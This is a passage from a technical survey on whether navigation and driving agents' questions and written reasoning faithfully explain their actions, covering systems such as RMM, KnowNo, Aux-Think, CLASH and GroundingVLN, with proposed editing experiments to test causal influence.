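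Zhang and colleagues used the scores to calculate how much of the model's most influential image area was irrelevant background. Across 41 tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with success, the strongest of five correlations they calculated with different cut-offs. Some of the tasks were familiar and others new, and a new task might increase reliance on the background and reduce success for separate reasons.

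Makowski and colleagues applied the score to four indoor route-following agents at 200 decision points where they had marked the image regions relevant to the next move. Of the most influential 1% of pixels, 66% fell inside the marked regions for CorrectNav and 48% for NaVILA. With integrated gradients, the figures were 52% and 47%. The comparison measures agreement with human judgement, so it doesn't show that the blurring method is more faithful. In the word-erasure test, human choices were the less faithful ones. Blurring's advantage is that it measures changes in the agent's own action.

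### Checking a displayed label

Suppose an agent's display reads "target visible". A developer can train a probe to predict from the agent's internal state whether the target is visible or hidden. If the probe fails, the display probably has little basis in that state, although a better probe might still succeed.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to reconstruct a language-model agent's internal map of a grid world. Some of the agent's mistakes in the real grid were correct moves on the reconstructed map, which suggests that it had misjudged where something was. The evidence that the map caused the moves is weaker, because the experiments that altered the internal state were preliminary.

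The Layout-aware Dreamer needs no separate probe for rooms because its room label is already read from its internal state. To test whether the room information in that state affects the agent's choices, an experimenter could shift the state towards "kitchen" at a junction and check whether this changes the agent's choice more often than equally large shifts in random directions.

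## Questions that an agent asks its guide

Some agents ask for help as they travel. A person who reads "Should I turn left here?" on a robot's display will probably conclude that the robot has noticed a left turn and just become unsure whether to take it. Whether that is true depends on what triggers the question and what information the component that writes it receives.

### The Recursive Mental Model

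*RMM* (Roman, Bisk and colleagues, 2020) trained a pair of agents, called the Recursive Mental Model, to hold whole conversations about a route. One agent moves and asks questions while the other answers.

RMM learned from Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation (CVDN), a dataset of 2,050 conversations in 83 scanned houses. Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) collected it for *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* by pairing online workers as navigator and guide. The navigator received a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", moved through the house and could stop at any time to type a question. The guide watched the same view and could play an animation of the next five steps along the shortest path to the goal. The NDH task, on which Qi and colleagues tested ORIST, comes from these conversations.

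RMM has three components, each with its own inputs:

| Component | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Current view, name of the target | A question |
| Guide | Views along the next five steps of the shortest path, name of the target, latest question | An answer |
| Navigator | Name of the target, dialogue, current view, previous action | The next movement |

Once the three components have learned to imitate the human conversations, they are trained together. The system samples several questions, answers and paths, checks which combination brings the navigator closest to the goal, and uses the result to adjust all three components.

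The questioner runs at a fixed interval of four movements, because people in CVDN asked a question about every 4.5 steps. Deciding when to ask is a problem that Roman and colleagues left for future work.

### What the questions can reveal

The questioner does not receive the navigator's action probabilities, its internal state or the route so far. Suppose two navigators have the same view and the same target, but one is 99% sure of its next move and the other is split evenly between two doorways. The questioner is equally likely to write "Should I turn left here?" for either. The question may indicate that there is a turning on the left, since people asked such things in similar views, but it does not reflect the navigator's doubt. The question's timing shows only that the agent has made four more movements.

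The navigator's results did influence the questioner's training, which links the two indirectly. The questioner may have learned that certain questions tend to help in certain kinds of view. That would explain a general habit, but not what was uncertain at a particular junction.

The human questions that the questioner imitates also vary in how much they reveal. Thomason and colleagues classed 22.7% of the navigators' messages in 100 of the conversations as vacuous, such as "Ok, now where?" RMM's questions could be less coherent. One question, asked during a failed search for a fire extinguisher, began "lots of sink in this house, or wrong did."

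### How RMM chooses a question

The navigator does influence which of the sampled questions RMM uses. In the main version, the system samples three alternatives at a time. For each pair of question $q$ and answer $r$, the navigator simulates five movements, and the system follows the path with the highest probability:

$$(q^*, r^*, \tau^*) = \arg\max_{q,\,r,\,\tau}\; \prod_{t=1}^{5} p(a_t \mid I_t, h, q, r)$$

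Here $\tau$ is the simulated path, $a_t$ is its $t$-th movement, $I_t$ is the view at that point and $h$ is the earlier dialogue. During training, the system can compare paths by their distance to the goal. That distance is unavailable after training, so the agent compares them by the navigator's confidence instead.

Suppose the three questions are "Should I turn left?", "Do I go up the stairs?" and "Which way now?" After receiving the answers, the navigator gives each of the five movements a probability of 0.7 on the first path, 0.9 on the second and 0.8 on the third. The probabilities of the whole paths are $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so the system uses the question about the stairs. These numbers are invented.

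An observer can infer that the navigator was more confident after this exchange than after the other two, which is nearly the opposite of what a question normally suggests. If the navigator was torn between left and right, and the answer did not settle it, the question about turning left would tend not to be chosen. The confidence may also have little to do with the question. For example, a path along a straight corridor can have a high probability whatever the navigator asks. Confidence also does not mean that the path is right, and Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not guarantee progress.

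The simulated answers also appear to contain privileged information, because RMM's guide always receives views of the correct route. With a human guide, the agent would have to ask the person all three questions or simulate the answers without access to the correct route.

### Progress with and without dialogue

Roman and colleagues gave the navigator three levels of information: the target's name alone, the name with the latest question and answer, or the name with the full dialogue. They measured how many metres closer to the goal the navigator finished.

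| Navigator | Buildings | Target only | Last exchange | Full dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMM, three samples | New | 7.3 m | 5.5 m | 5.6 m |
| RMM, one sample | New | 6.1 m | 6.1 m | 5.1 m |
| Baseline without RMM's training | New | 6.8 m | 4.7 m | 4.6 m |
| RMM, three samples | Familiar | 18.9 m | 11.5 m | 14.0 m |
| RMM, one sample | Familiar | 18.7 m | 10.0 m | 13.3 m |

Adding dialogue to the target's name never improved the result and usually made it worse. Roman and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned how to search rather than how to use dialogue. In new buildings, sampling three alternatives instead of one improved the result by 0.5 m with the full dialogue and by 1.2 m with no dialogue, so the benefit of looking ahead does not depend on asking questions.

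The table gives no evidence that the content of the dialogue helped the navigator. It also doesn't show that the navigator ignored the dialogue, because an agent that ignored it should have made about the same progress in all three conditions. The drop in progress could mean that bad answers misled the navigator, or that longer inputs made the navigator harder to train.

Roman and colleagues also plotted progress against the number of questions. RMM's progress grew over the first 10 to 15 questions and then levelled off. But RMM asks a question every four movements, so an agent that has asked more questions has also walked further, and the extra walking alone could explain the gain.

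Human-written dialogue worked somewhat better. Thomason and colleagues trained a simple navigator on the CVDN conversations and tested it on single stretches of route in new buildings. The navigator advanced 1.90 m with only the target's name and 2.35 m with the full dialogue, a statistically significant difference. Some of RMM's trouble may therefore come from the quality of its generated language.

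Even a good result would need to be compared with that of a model without the language. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) examined a task in which an agent moves through a building to answer a question about it. A version of the model that never received the question did better than the full model.

### The fixed-answer test

Even if dialogue did improve RMM's progress, the questions might have contributed nothing. The guide receives the next five steps of the shortest path, so it can give useful directions whatever the questioner writes. *DialNav* (Han, Min and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about all-knowing guides in general, noting that even a vague "help" can get a perfect answer.

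An experimenter could separate the influence of the question from that of the answer as follows.

1. Stop the agent just after an exchange and save the question, the answer and the agent's state. Turn off sampling, so that the navigator always makes its most probable movement.
2. Keep the answer fixed and change the question, first to a paraphrase and then to a question about a different doorway. Record the next five movements each time.
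3. Restore the question and change the answer, first to a paraphrase and then to directions towards a different doorway. Record the movements again.
4. Return to the moment before the answer. Give the guide the original question, the paraphrase and the question about a different doorway in turn, and record its answers and the resulting movements.

Steps 2 to 4 use the paraphrase as the baseline for the content effect. Step 2 measures how much the navigator relies on the question, which is possible because RMM's navigator reads its own questions as part of the dialogue. Step 3 measures how much it relies on the answer, and step 4 shows whether the question affects what the guide writes. If only step 3 has an effect, the question serves only to request help, and its wording explains nothing about the route.

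Short answers should be treated separately because their meaning can depend on the question. If the guide writes "yes", changing "Should I turn left?" to "Should I turn right?" should redirect a competent navigator. Thomason and colleagues found that only 3.9% of the guides' messages in CVDN could not be understood without the question.

Thomason and colleagues ran a test similar to step 2, training one navigator on the last answer alone and another on the answer with its question. Adding the question raised progress from 2.05 m to 2.27 m in one set of new buildings but lowered it from 2.05 m to 1.83 m in another, so it had no consistent benefit. However, the test compared separately trained navigators and removed the question instead of changing its meaning.

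The fire extinguisher search also provides weak evidence about step 4. The baseline's guide answered four different questions in a row with the same directions to a bathroom, "turn right, then another right". The navigator had moved between questions, so the guide seems to have ignored the route as well as the questions. This is only one trip, which Roman and colleagues chose as an example of failure.

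### When the guide needs the question

Han, Min and colleagues changed the task so that the guide knows the building but not where the navigator is. The guide has to work out the navigator's position from the question before giving directions. They collected 2,231 human conversations under this rule. In a sample of 100, 97% of the opening exchanges included a description of the navigator's surroundings.

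They then built agents for the task and replaced individual components. The results below are for familiar buildings.

| Change to the agents | Successful trips |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Question writer without pretraining | 27.7% |
| General vision-language model writes the questions | 27.3% |
| Answer writer without pretraining | 11.7% |
| General language model writes the answers | 22.2% |

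Changing the answer writer affected whether the agent reached its goal, but changing the question writer made almost no difference. Another language model rated the general vision-language model's questions 9.0 out of 10 for fluency, against 4.7 for the other question writer's. A person would probably find the more fluent questions more convincing, but they did not help the agent reach its goal.

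The guide was partly responsible. It misjudged the navigator's position by 22.6 m on average, so even an excellent description was unlikely to produce the right directions. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gave the guide a better model for locating the navigator, and success rose from 50.6% to 58.2% in familiar buildings and from 25.7% to 29.1% in new ones. That model works from the navigator's question, so the gain suggests that the question's content now influences where the navigator goes. The question explains how the guide located the navigator, but not why the navigator needed help.

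The timing of the questions is more informative in this system than in RMM. The agent asks when its confidence falls below 0.9, so each question is a sign of low confidence. The agent asked 4.7 questions per trip in familiar buildings and 11.1 in new ones. However, a separate component writes the questions, so their wording may not describe the choice that lowered the agent's confidence.

Han, Min and colleagues compared this kind of rule, a confidence threshold, with asking at fixed intervals. Asking more often was only weakly related to success when the intervals were fixed, but the relation was clearer with the threshold, up to about four exchanges per trip.

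### AIUTA's rule for asking

AIUTA asks about the target instead of the route. In *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (2024), Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues designed it for CoIN, a task in which a person wants one particular object, such as a certain picture, but at first names only its category. The building contains about five other objects of that category on average.

When the agent detects a candidate, it goes through these steps:

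1. A vision-language model describes the candidate, and a language model asks it for further details.
2. The language model turns each detail into a check such as "Is the frame black?" The vision-language model must choose among yes, no and "I don't know".
3. The system measures how uncertain each choice is and removes uncertain details from the description.
4. The language model scores how well the remaining description matches what the person has said so far.
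5. At a score of 7 or more, the agent stops at the object. Below 5, it moves on. From 5 up to 7, it asks the person a question, adds the answer to its list of facts and scores the object again.

The uncertainty in step 3 is the normalised entropy of the three probabilities:

$$u = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

The uncertainty score is 0 when one choice has all the probability and 1 when all three are equally likely. The system treats anything above 0.75 as uncertain. For example, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.58, so the detail can stay, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.94, so the system removes it.

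An observer who sees a question can infer that the score was between 5 and 7, which faithfully explains why the agent asked at that moment. But a language model scores the match, and the entropy affects the score only through the description. The model writes the question in the same response as the score, and the question may not be about the detail that made the match doubtful. An experimenter could test this by changing one detail in the description, such as the colour of the frame, and checking whether the score and the question change accordingly.

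Taioli and colleagues tested two parts of the procedure by switching them off. One checks the description for uncertain details, and the other skips the question when the score is below 5.

| Checks details | Skips poor matches | Successful searches | Questions per successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9.21% | 3.57 |
| No | Yes | 8.55% | 2.69 |
| Yes | No | 9.87% | 4.60 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.47% | 1.68 |

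Skipping poor matches improved success only when the agent also checked its description. This makes sense, since a score based on false details is a poor reason to reject an object. The complete agent succeeded more often than the version that did neither and asked fewer than half as many questions, so the rule for asking affected its behaviour.

On the main benchmark, AIUTA succeeded in 6.7% to 14.4% of searches, depending on the set of objects. The same exploration method without AIUTA succeeded in at most 0.4%. In these tests, a vision-language model with a picture of the target answered the agent's questions in place of a person. In a smaller test of 40 easier searches, the agent succeeded in 42.5% both with this simulated user and with real people, though it asked real people slightly more questions on average (1.29 against 1.10).

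These success rates depend on both the quality of the questions and the agent's skill at finding its way, so Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026) score the questions separately in *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*. They also trained a smaller agent that rates each candidate as a mismatch, unsure or a match, and asks only when unsure. It learned from about 16,000 examples, mostly written by a larger model, so its "unsure" ratings may reflect when the larger model would have been unsure. Researchers would need to test how well these ratings track the agent's own errors.

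*GG-Nav* (2026) reports 31.9% success on the set of CoIN objects where AIUTA reached 14.4%. Its full model also asks more questions than simpler versions.

### Questions that list the agent's options

In KnowNo, a system for robots that handle objects, the wording of the question also comes from the measured uncertainty. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, have a language model propose four possible next steps, add "an option not listed here" and give each option a confidence $f(y)$. The robot keeps the set

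$$C = \{\,y : f(y) \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}$$

If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the set. Suppose the instruction is to put the bowl in the microwave, and the threshold $1-\hat q$ is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot asks which of the two the person means. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, it takes the plastic bowl without asking.

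Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using 400 example situations with known correct answers. If new situations resemble the examples and the person answers correctly, the robot will choose the right step at least as often as the user specified. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, a real robot chose correctly in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose correctly in 62%.

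A KnowNo question explains why the robot asked and which options it was considering, but not why the model gave those options the confidence it did. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the planner, it favoured options labelled D and E over A and B. The system still met its target, but only by asking for help in 86% of cases. Some options may have appeared in its questions partly because of their letter, while a person reading the question would probably assume that the situation was ambiguous.

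### Answers limited by the question

An all-knowing guide can make any question useful, and measuring the agent's uncertainty does not solve this problem. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask When It Pays* that agents in earlier work that asked only when uncertain could still receive directions along the correct route. Their own system, TANDEM, is designed so that the agent chooses one of four types of question, and each type limits what the guide may reveal. For example, the guide cannot give directions in reply to a question about the target's appearance, or describe the target in reply to a question about its room.

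Zhao and colleagues also give less credit for a success with each question the agent asks, and the reduction is larger for questions that typically reveal more. A success counts as $e^{-0.240} \approx 0.79$ of a success after one question about the route, and as $e^{-0.103} \approx 0.90$ after one request to confirm an object.

However, TANDEM uses a language model rather than a numerical threshold to decide when to ask. The model receives the costs, the remaining question budget and the facts collected so far, and decides whether to ask, move or stop. *SAIN* (2026) describes more explicit triggers. Its robot asks about the route at branches where it has not asked before, until it has confirmed the target. It asks about a candidate object only when the object is close and has stayed stable across several camera frames. An observer can check whether those conditions held, but cannot check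 the language model's reasons for asking in TANDEM.

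## Written reasoning in indoor instruction-following agents

Many agents that follow route instructions write a rationale at each step, from one sentence to several paragraphs about the scene, their progress and the next move. Unlike a question to a guide, this text gets no reply, so it can affect the route only if the agent uses it. Some recent agents can't use it because they choose the move before they write the text.

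NavGPT, from 2024, turned camera views into written descriptions and gave them to GPT-4 with the instruction and a record of earlier steps. GPT-4, which had no training in navigation, wrote out its reasoning along with its choice of move. NavCoT, from the same year, trained an open model to write its reasoning before choosing. *EvolveNav* reports that NavGPT succeeded on 34% of Room-to-Room routes in new buildings and NavCoT on 40%. DUET, a specialised network that writes no reasoning, succeeded on 72%. Later developers therefore had reason to train agents on reasoning text both to make them easier to understand and to improve their navigation.

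### Text that follows the decision

EvolveNav's prompt ends with a slot for the action and then a slot for the reasoning. The action slot holds a decision marker at position $m$. A small network scores the possible moves using only the language model's internal state at that position:

$$h_m = F(x_1, \dots, x_m), \qquad a = f_{\text{action}}(h_m)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are the prompt's contents up to and including the marker. The reasoning starts at position $m+1$, so neither equation includes it. *EvolveNav* still describes the action as chosen "under the guidance of" the reasoning, and does not specify which positions can draw on which. Its language model, Vicuna-7B, normally works from left to right, and unless the developers changed this, the reasoning cannot affect the move at that step. It should not affect later moves either, since the agent's history consists of its earlier actions.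 An experimenter could test this by stopping the model at the marker and checking whether every move stays the same. Stopping there would also save the roughly 2.5 seconds per step that the model takes to write the reasoning.

The decision may instead influence the text, because the words after the marker can depend on the state that determined the move. The text could then be an accurate report of a decision already made. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the state at the marker and record whether the text changes along with the move.

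Training gives the text another route to the action. The training penalty adds the error in the text to the error in the action, and both adjust the same network. To build the reference text for each step, the developers ran a captioning program on the correct next view, extracted up to five landmarks from the caption, and inserted them into a fixed sentence with the direction of the view. They compared several kinds of reference text:

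| Reference text in training | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|
| None | 70.11% |
| Free-form reasoning | 69.39% |
| Direction only | 67.05% |
| Landmarks only | 68.32% |
| Direction and landmarks | 71.26% |

Only one kind of text helped, by about one point. If every version put the decision marker first, these differences come entirely from what the network learned in training.

In a second stage of training, the agent's own sentence replaces the reference text whenever its action is correct. The developers intended this to add variety, and the agent did begin to mention details that the captions had missed, such as wood panelling. However, the rule checks only the action. If the agent picks the right doorway but writes about a painting that had nothing to do with the choice, that sentence still becomes training text. In a separate exercise, the model has to tell the correct sentence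 from one written for another view. This may limit such errors, but it also tests only whether a sentence fits the correct move.

### Explanations learned from before-and-after views

In *ExplaiNavility*, Raccagni, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to produce an explanation, such as "Go right towards the sofa", and a short label, such as "turned right". A scoring layer picks the next position from the model's internal state. The language model generates the two texts separately, and they are side outputs, as in EvolveNav.

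To create the reference explanations, Raccagni and colleagues gave another model, Gemma 3, the views before and after each move on the Room-to-Room routes. They asked it to describe the action that explained the change, in a fixed format with a direction and an object. The short labels came from the simulator.

Suppose the instruction is to pass the sofa and enter the kitchen, and the route turns right. Gemma compares the two views and generates "Go right towards the sofa." The sentence would be the same whether the agent turned right because it saw the kitchen door, because it had learned to prefer wide openings, or at random. Training on such sentences can teach the agent to report which way it is going and what lies there, but not why it chose that way, because the sentences contain no information about the agent's computation. Reports of direction and surroundings can be checked against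 the simulator.

When the agent makes a mistake, even the direction in its explanation may be wrong. The reference sentences describe correct moves, so the agent might describe the move it should have made while the scoring layer picks another. Raccagni and colleagues do not report how often the sentences match the moves. In their published example, the explanation for the last step is "Go forward towards the hot tub", but the label is "Stop". This may be because stopping produces no second view for Gemma to compare with the first.

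Training with explanations raised the success rate in new buildings from 64% to 67%. But the agent's average final distance from the goal also rose, from 2.32 m to 3.48 m, so the results are mixed.

### Reasoning before and after the move

In *Aux-Think*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if an agent writes its reasoning before or after choosing a move. They trained four versions of one agent on a form of Room-to-Room in which the agent moves in short steps and turns. One version only chose moves, one wrote reasoning before each move, and one wrote it after. The fourth, called Aux-Think, practised writing reasoning as a separate task during training but chose its moves without writing any.

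| Version | Success in new buildings | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35.1% | 1.25 s |
| Reasoning before the move | 11.4% | 30.62 s |
| Reasoning after the move | 29.0% | 28.97 s |
| Aux-Think: reasoning in training only | 41.3% | 1.25 s |

The two versions that wrote as they travelled did poorly, which Wang and colleagues called "Inference-time Reasoning Collapse". On routes of more than 70 steps, both had success rates close to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned to reason only along correct routes. Once an agent strays, it has to reason about situations unlike those in its training, and each mistake takes it further off course. Giving the text less weight in training helped a little, but the best version that reasoned first succeeded only 15.9% of the time.

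The version that reasons afterwards helps to separate the effect of writing the text from the effect of training on it. Its text comes too late to affect the move, and its memory contains camera frames rather than earlier text. Wang and colleagues suggest that having to write an explanation disturbs the agent's internal state. In a model that writes from left to right, that disturbance can come only from training, so training on the text is probably why this version scores six points lower than the one without reasoning.

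The gap between 29.0% and 11.4% is more informative about whether the text affects the agent's moves, because both versions learned from the same reasoning and moves, in opposite orders. It is good evidence that text written before the move changes what the agent does, but it doesn't show that the text's meaning is responsible. The reference texts were mostly 200 or 300 words long, and a passage of that length between the images and the move might disrupt the choice regardless of its content.

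However, the meaning of the text may be the cause, because the model that wrote the reference texts had already received the correct action. The prompt told it to write as if pondering, with expressions such as "Hmm" and "wait", but its text still tended to support the right answer. An agent trained to read this text before moving could learn to take its move from the text and rely less on the images. On a real trip, it would depend on its own, less reliable text. The reasoning would then both faithfully explain the move and cause the failure. An experimenter could test this by inserting the reference text into the finished agent at the same positions and checking whether it recovers, then inserting text that supports a wrong turn.

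Aux-Think avoids the problem by not writing out its reasoning as it navigates. An operator can still get a rationale with a different prompt, but that rationale comes from a separate run of the model and cannot have caused the move. Another training method also matched Aux-Think's gain over the version without reasoning. When Wang and colleagues left out the reasoning and trained the agent to predict its next three moves instead of one, its success rate rose to 41.4%, about the same as Aux-Think's 41.3%.

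### Prompts that ask for reasoning

Models without navigation training may respond differently, since nobody has taught them to write a particular kind of rationale. *VLN-MME* (Zhao, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested six such models, using either a written history of moves or a written map of connected positions as memory. Agents either chose each move directly or also reasoned beforehand, reviewed the choice afterwards, or did both. The table shows some results for agents with a written history on Room-to-Room routes.

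| Model | Success, direct choice | Success, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 36.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5% | 21.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 13.5% | 8.0% |

GPT-5's drop is small and may be due to chance. Reasoning did help in some cases, such as raising InternVL3-2B's success rate at finding an object from 21.5% to 25.0%. But no reasoning prompt helped consistently across models and tasks.

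Zhao and colleagues found that the models often did not follow the reasoning instructions. When told to reason from the history and the map, they tended to write about the current view and the latest part of the instruction. A heading such as "progress estimation" in the output is therefore not evidence that the model compared its progress with its earlier moves. Because the models may not have done the reasoning the prompt described, their low success rate does not show that reasoning is useless to a navigator.

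In the same study, a model could also mention a staircase in its reasoning and then walk past it in a loop. The text described the scene correctly, but recognizing the stairs did not lead the agent to climb them. A reader who checks only whether the rationale matches the image can easily miss this kind of mismatch.

### Diagnosing failures from recorded reasoning

Developers often read recorded rationales to find out why a trip failed. Zhao and colleagues built a viewer that shows each panoramic image alongside the model's full output, the resulting move and the agent's history. They used published rationales from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to argue that the model neglects the agent's history.

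This argument assumes that the rationale lists everything that influenced the move. The prompt included the history, which could have affected the move without appearing in the rationale. An experimenter could test the history's influence by giving the agent a different history at the same position and recording whether the move changes.

The agent's behaviour provides better evidence. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 trips by Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a written map, of which 148 failed. In 17 failures the model produced faulty output, and in 106 of the other 131 the agent went round in loops, which anyone can count without trusting a rationale. The causes of the loops are less certain. Zhao and colleagues attribute 37 to poor recognition of regions such as kitchens, 30 to trouble with stairs and 25 to poor object detection. The 52 successful trips match the 26.0% success rate of the version that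 writes no reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues probably inferred these causes from the agent's views and moves. The agent also looped in 42 of the successful trips, so a loop alone does not explain why a trip failed.

An example in *Aux-Think* shows how an agent's written rationale can mislead someone diagnosing its error. The agent that reasons before acting wrote that it had not yet crossed the room, then moved forward 75 cm when it should have turned right. Wang and colleagues blame the faulty reasoning for the move. But the agent that reasons after acting made the same wrong move and then wrote a similar misreading of the scene, so its text cannot have caused the move. In each agent, a single misperception may have caused both the mistaken sentence and the mistaken move. If so, correcting the sentence would not necessarily correct the move.

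Recorded reasoning can still suggest hypotheses about why a model fails, but it does not establish the cause. If a model repeatedly writes that no doorway is visible, a developer can test whether it recognizes doorways in images.

### A reason that cites another model

*CLASH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) combines a small navigation network with a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It uses conformal prediction to decide when to consult the large model, as KnowNo does to decide when to ask questions. If the small network has only one plausible option, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the large model receives the small network's suggestion along with the images and the instruction. The large model then writes five numbered remarks, including one that evaluates the suggestion, and gives its choice a confidence score.

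In one published trip, the large model endorsed the suggested move at six of the ten steps. It typically named the option that "the smart agent" preferred and added, "based on my thinking, I think this choice is correct." An earlier remark in each list gave a visual reason, such as the option being closest to the hallway. The endorsement itself included the source of the suggestion but no reason for accepting it.

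The endorsement also does not show how much the suggestion affected the large model's choice. The model may have picked the hallway independently, or accepted the suggestion and then described the hallway to fit. Research on language models often tests whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer, but CLASH's prompt requires the model to discuss the suggestion, so its mention reveals little. A better test would replace the suggestion with another plausible option, keep everything else fixed, and count how often the model endorses the replacement.

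The large model's text also does not settle the move. When the two models disagree, CLASH blends their preferences:

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{small}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{large}}, \qquad \alpha=\min\left(\frac{|C|}{10},\,0.9\right)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of plausible options, $p_{\text{small}}$ contains the small network's probabilities, and $p_{\text{large}}$ gives the large model's confidence to its chosen option and zero to the others. In one published case, the small network gave option g10 a probability of 0.56 and g8 a probability of 0.43, while the large model preferred g8. With two plausible options, $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the large model's confidence was 0.9, as in most of the published rationales, the totals were

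$$p(\text{g10}) = 0.8 \times 0.56 \approx 0.45$$

$$p(\text{g8}) = 0.8 \times 0.43 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \approx 0.52$$

The agent went to g8. If the small network had instead given g10 a probability of 0.70 and g8 0.29, the totals would have been 0.56 for g10 and about 0.41 for g8, and the agent would have gone to g10 despite the large model's rationale. With two options and a confidence of 0.9, the large model can change the outcome only if the small network's probabilities differ by less than 0.225.

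Something similar happened at two steps near the end of the trip with the six endorsements. The large model wrote that the agent was close enough to the corner of the bed and should stop, but the small network favored continuing, and the blended decision was to continue. An operator reading the rationale would have expected the robot to stop, and would have needed the blending formula to understand why it kept moving.

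The blend succeeded on 64.64% of routes in new buildings, compared with 62.59% when the large model made the final decision whenever CLASH consulted it. Wang, He and colleagues also report that CLASH sometimes did slightly worse than the small network alone on the usual measure of success, which is whether the agent stops within 3 m of the goal. In simulation, the reasoning changed some individual moves but made little difference to how many trips succeeded.

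### Coordinates for claims about the scene

A rationale such as "the sofa is on the right" is hard to check when the image contains two sofas. *Grounding VLN* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents GroundingVLN, an agent that attaches image coordinates to such claims. Before each move, the agent recalls its history, describes the current view, estimates its progress and plans the next goal. When it mentions a relevant object, it writes the object's name and its horizontal and vertical coordinates, each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It uses a separate tag for objects it has seen before, so a reader can also check whether it has confused two similar objects.

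For a forward move, the agent also outputs a target pixel for a path planner, as in Goal2Pixel, so changing that pixel would redirect the robot. The object coordinates are less closely tied to the move, because the model can choose the target from the image without using the objects it listed.

Coordinates in an agent's written reasoning let a reader check its claims about the scene, but they don't show that the agent used those claims to choose its action. For example, an agent might write that a door is at (420, 610) and pick a target beside it. A reader can check whether that point falls on a door or on something else, such as a cupboard. Even if the door is there, the agent may have chosen the target because of a gap in the furniture.

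Li and colleagues checked the objects by hand in 100 trips. When the agent located them correctly, its action was correct nearly twice as often as when it didn't. The agent may use the objects it names, but a clear view could also make both the objects and the right action easier to identify. Comparing correct and incorrect coordinates in equally difficult views would reduce this problem, and changing the coordinates in a single view would avoid it.

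Their comparisons of different versions of the agent leave the same question open:

| Version of GroundingVLN | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 69.9% |
| Without object tags | 66.1% |
| Trained without matching objects across views | 62.2% |

Success was lower with mismatched object tags than with no tags. The agent may rely on the tags, so that false ones mislead it, but contradictory training examples could also have damaged its general understanding of scenes.

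GroundingVLN reasons before it moves and still navigates well, with the full agent scoring 69.9% on the same kind of task where Wang and colleagues found a collapse. Writing out reasoning before acting therefore doesn't always make an agent navigate badly. But GroundingVLN differs from their agents in many ways, including its use of depth, a path planner and further training by reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show that the reasoning helps.

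### The missing editing experiment

None of the six papers on these agents reports, in its main experiments, how rewriting the agent's own reasoning while keeping the images fixed affects its next move. Researchers have made such edits in driving models and on a robot arm. The closest example among indoor agents is *StopWatch*, where Liu and colleagues corrected the object list and distance that the agent read before moving. Makowski and colleagues made AwareVLN reason more often but did not rewrite its reasoning.

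Zhao and colleagues tested outside advice on 25 routes on which every open model had failed. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped or went badly wrong, it could consult a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which supplied reasoning and suggested plans and actions. Success rose from 0% to 52% (13 routes). In a separate test, adding examples of typical failures to the prompt raised success to between 12% and 16%.

The advice probably influenced the moves, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the suggested actions, and it had no condition with wrong or irrelevant advice. The agent might also have completed some of these routes on a second attempt without advice, because Zhao and colleagues had selected routes on which it had failed. If the system used the correct route to detect a wrong turn, the offer of help was itself a hint that the agent had made a mistake. The advice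 came from another model, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B would follow its own reasoning similarly.

GroundingVLN would suit the missing experiment. At a junction with two doors, an experimenter could save the agent's reasoning, replace the relevant door's coordinates with those of the other door, and let the agent choose its target pixel again. A paraphrase with the original coordinates would provide the baseline. The experimenter would have to remove any target pixel from the inserted text so that the agent couldn't simply copy it. If the agent targeted the second door much more often after the edit than after the paraphrase, the landmark named in the reasoning would be part of the reason for its move. If it still targeted the first door, it would be relying on the image or on some other part of its reasoning.

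## Reasoning text in driving models: ORION, AutoVLA and Alpamayo

Two studies from 2026 ran the editing experiment that is missing for indoor agents on driving models. They rewrote the reasoning text of trained models, kept the camera images fixed and measured how far the planned path moved. Together they cover ORION, AutoVLA, Alpamayo R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The text influences the path in all four models, but only Alpamayo 1.5's path responds consistently to what the text means. Judging the models by how often their text and path agree would have favored ORION or AutoVLA instead.

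These results do not predict how much an indoor agent relies on its text. A car's recent motion largely determines where it will be in the next few seconds, so a driving model can plan a reasonable path without much reasoning. An indoor agent's last few steps are less useful for choosing a direction at a junction.

### How the text reaches the path

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, describe a language model that answers a series of questions about the road. Its answers describe the scene, list the important objects and give a driving decision with reasons. The model then combines the camera features, its memory of earlier frames and its own answers into a planning token, a list of 4,096 numbers. A separate planner turns the token into a path:

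$$h = f(o, z), \qquad a = g(h, c)$$

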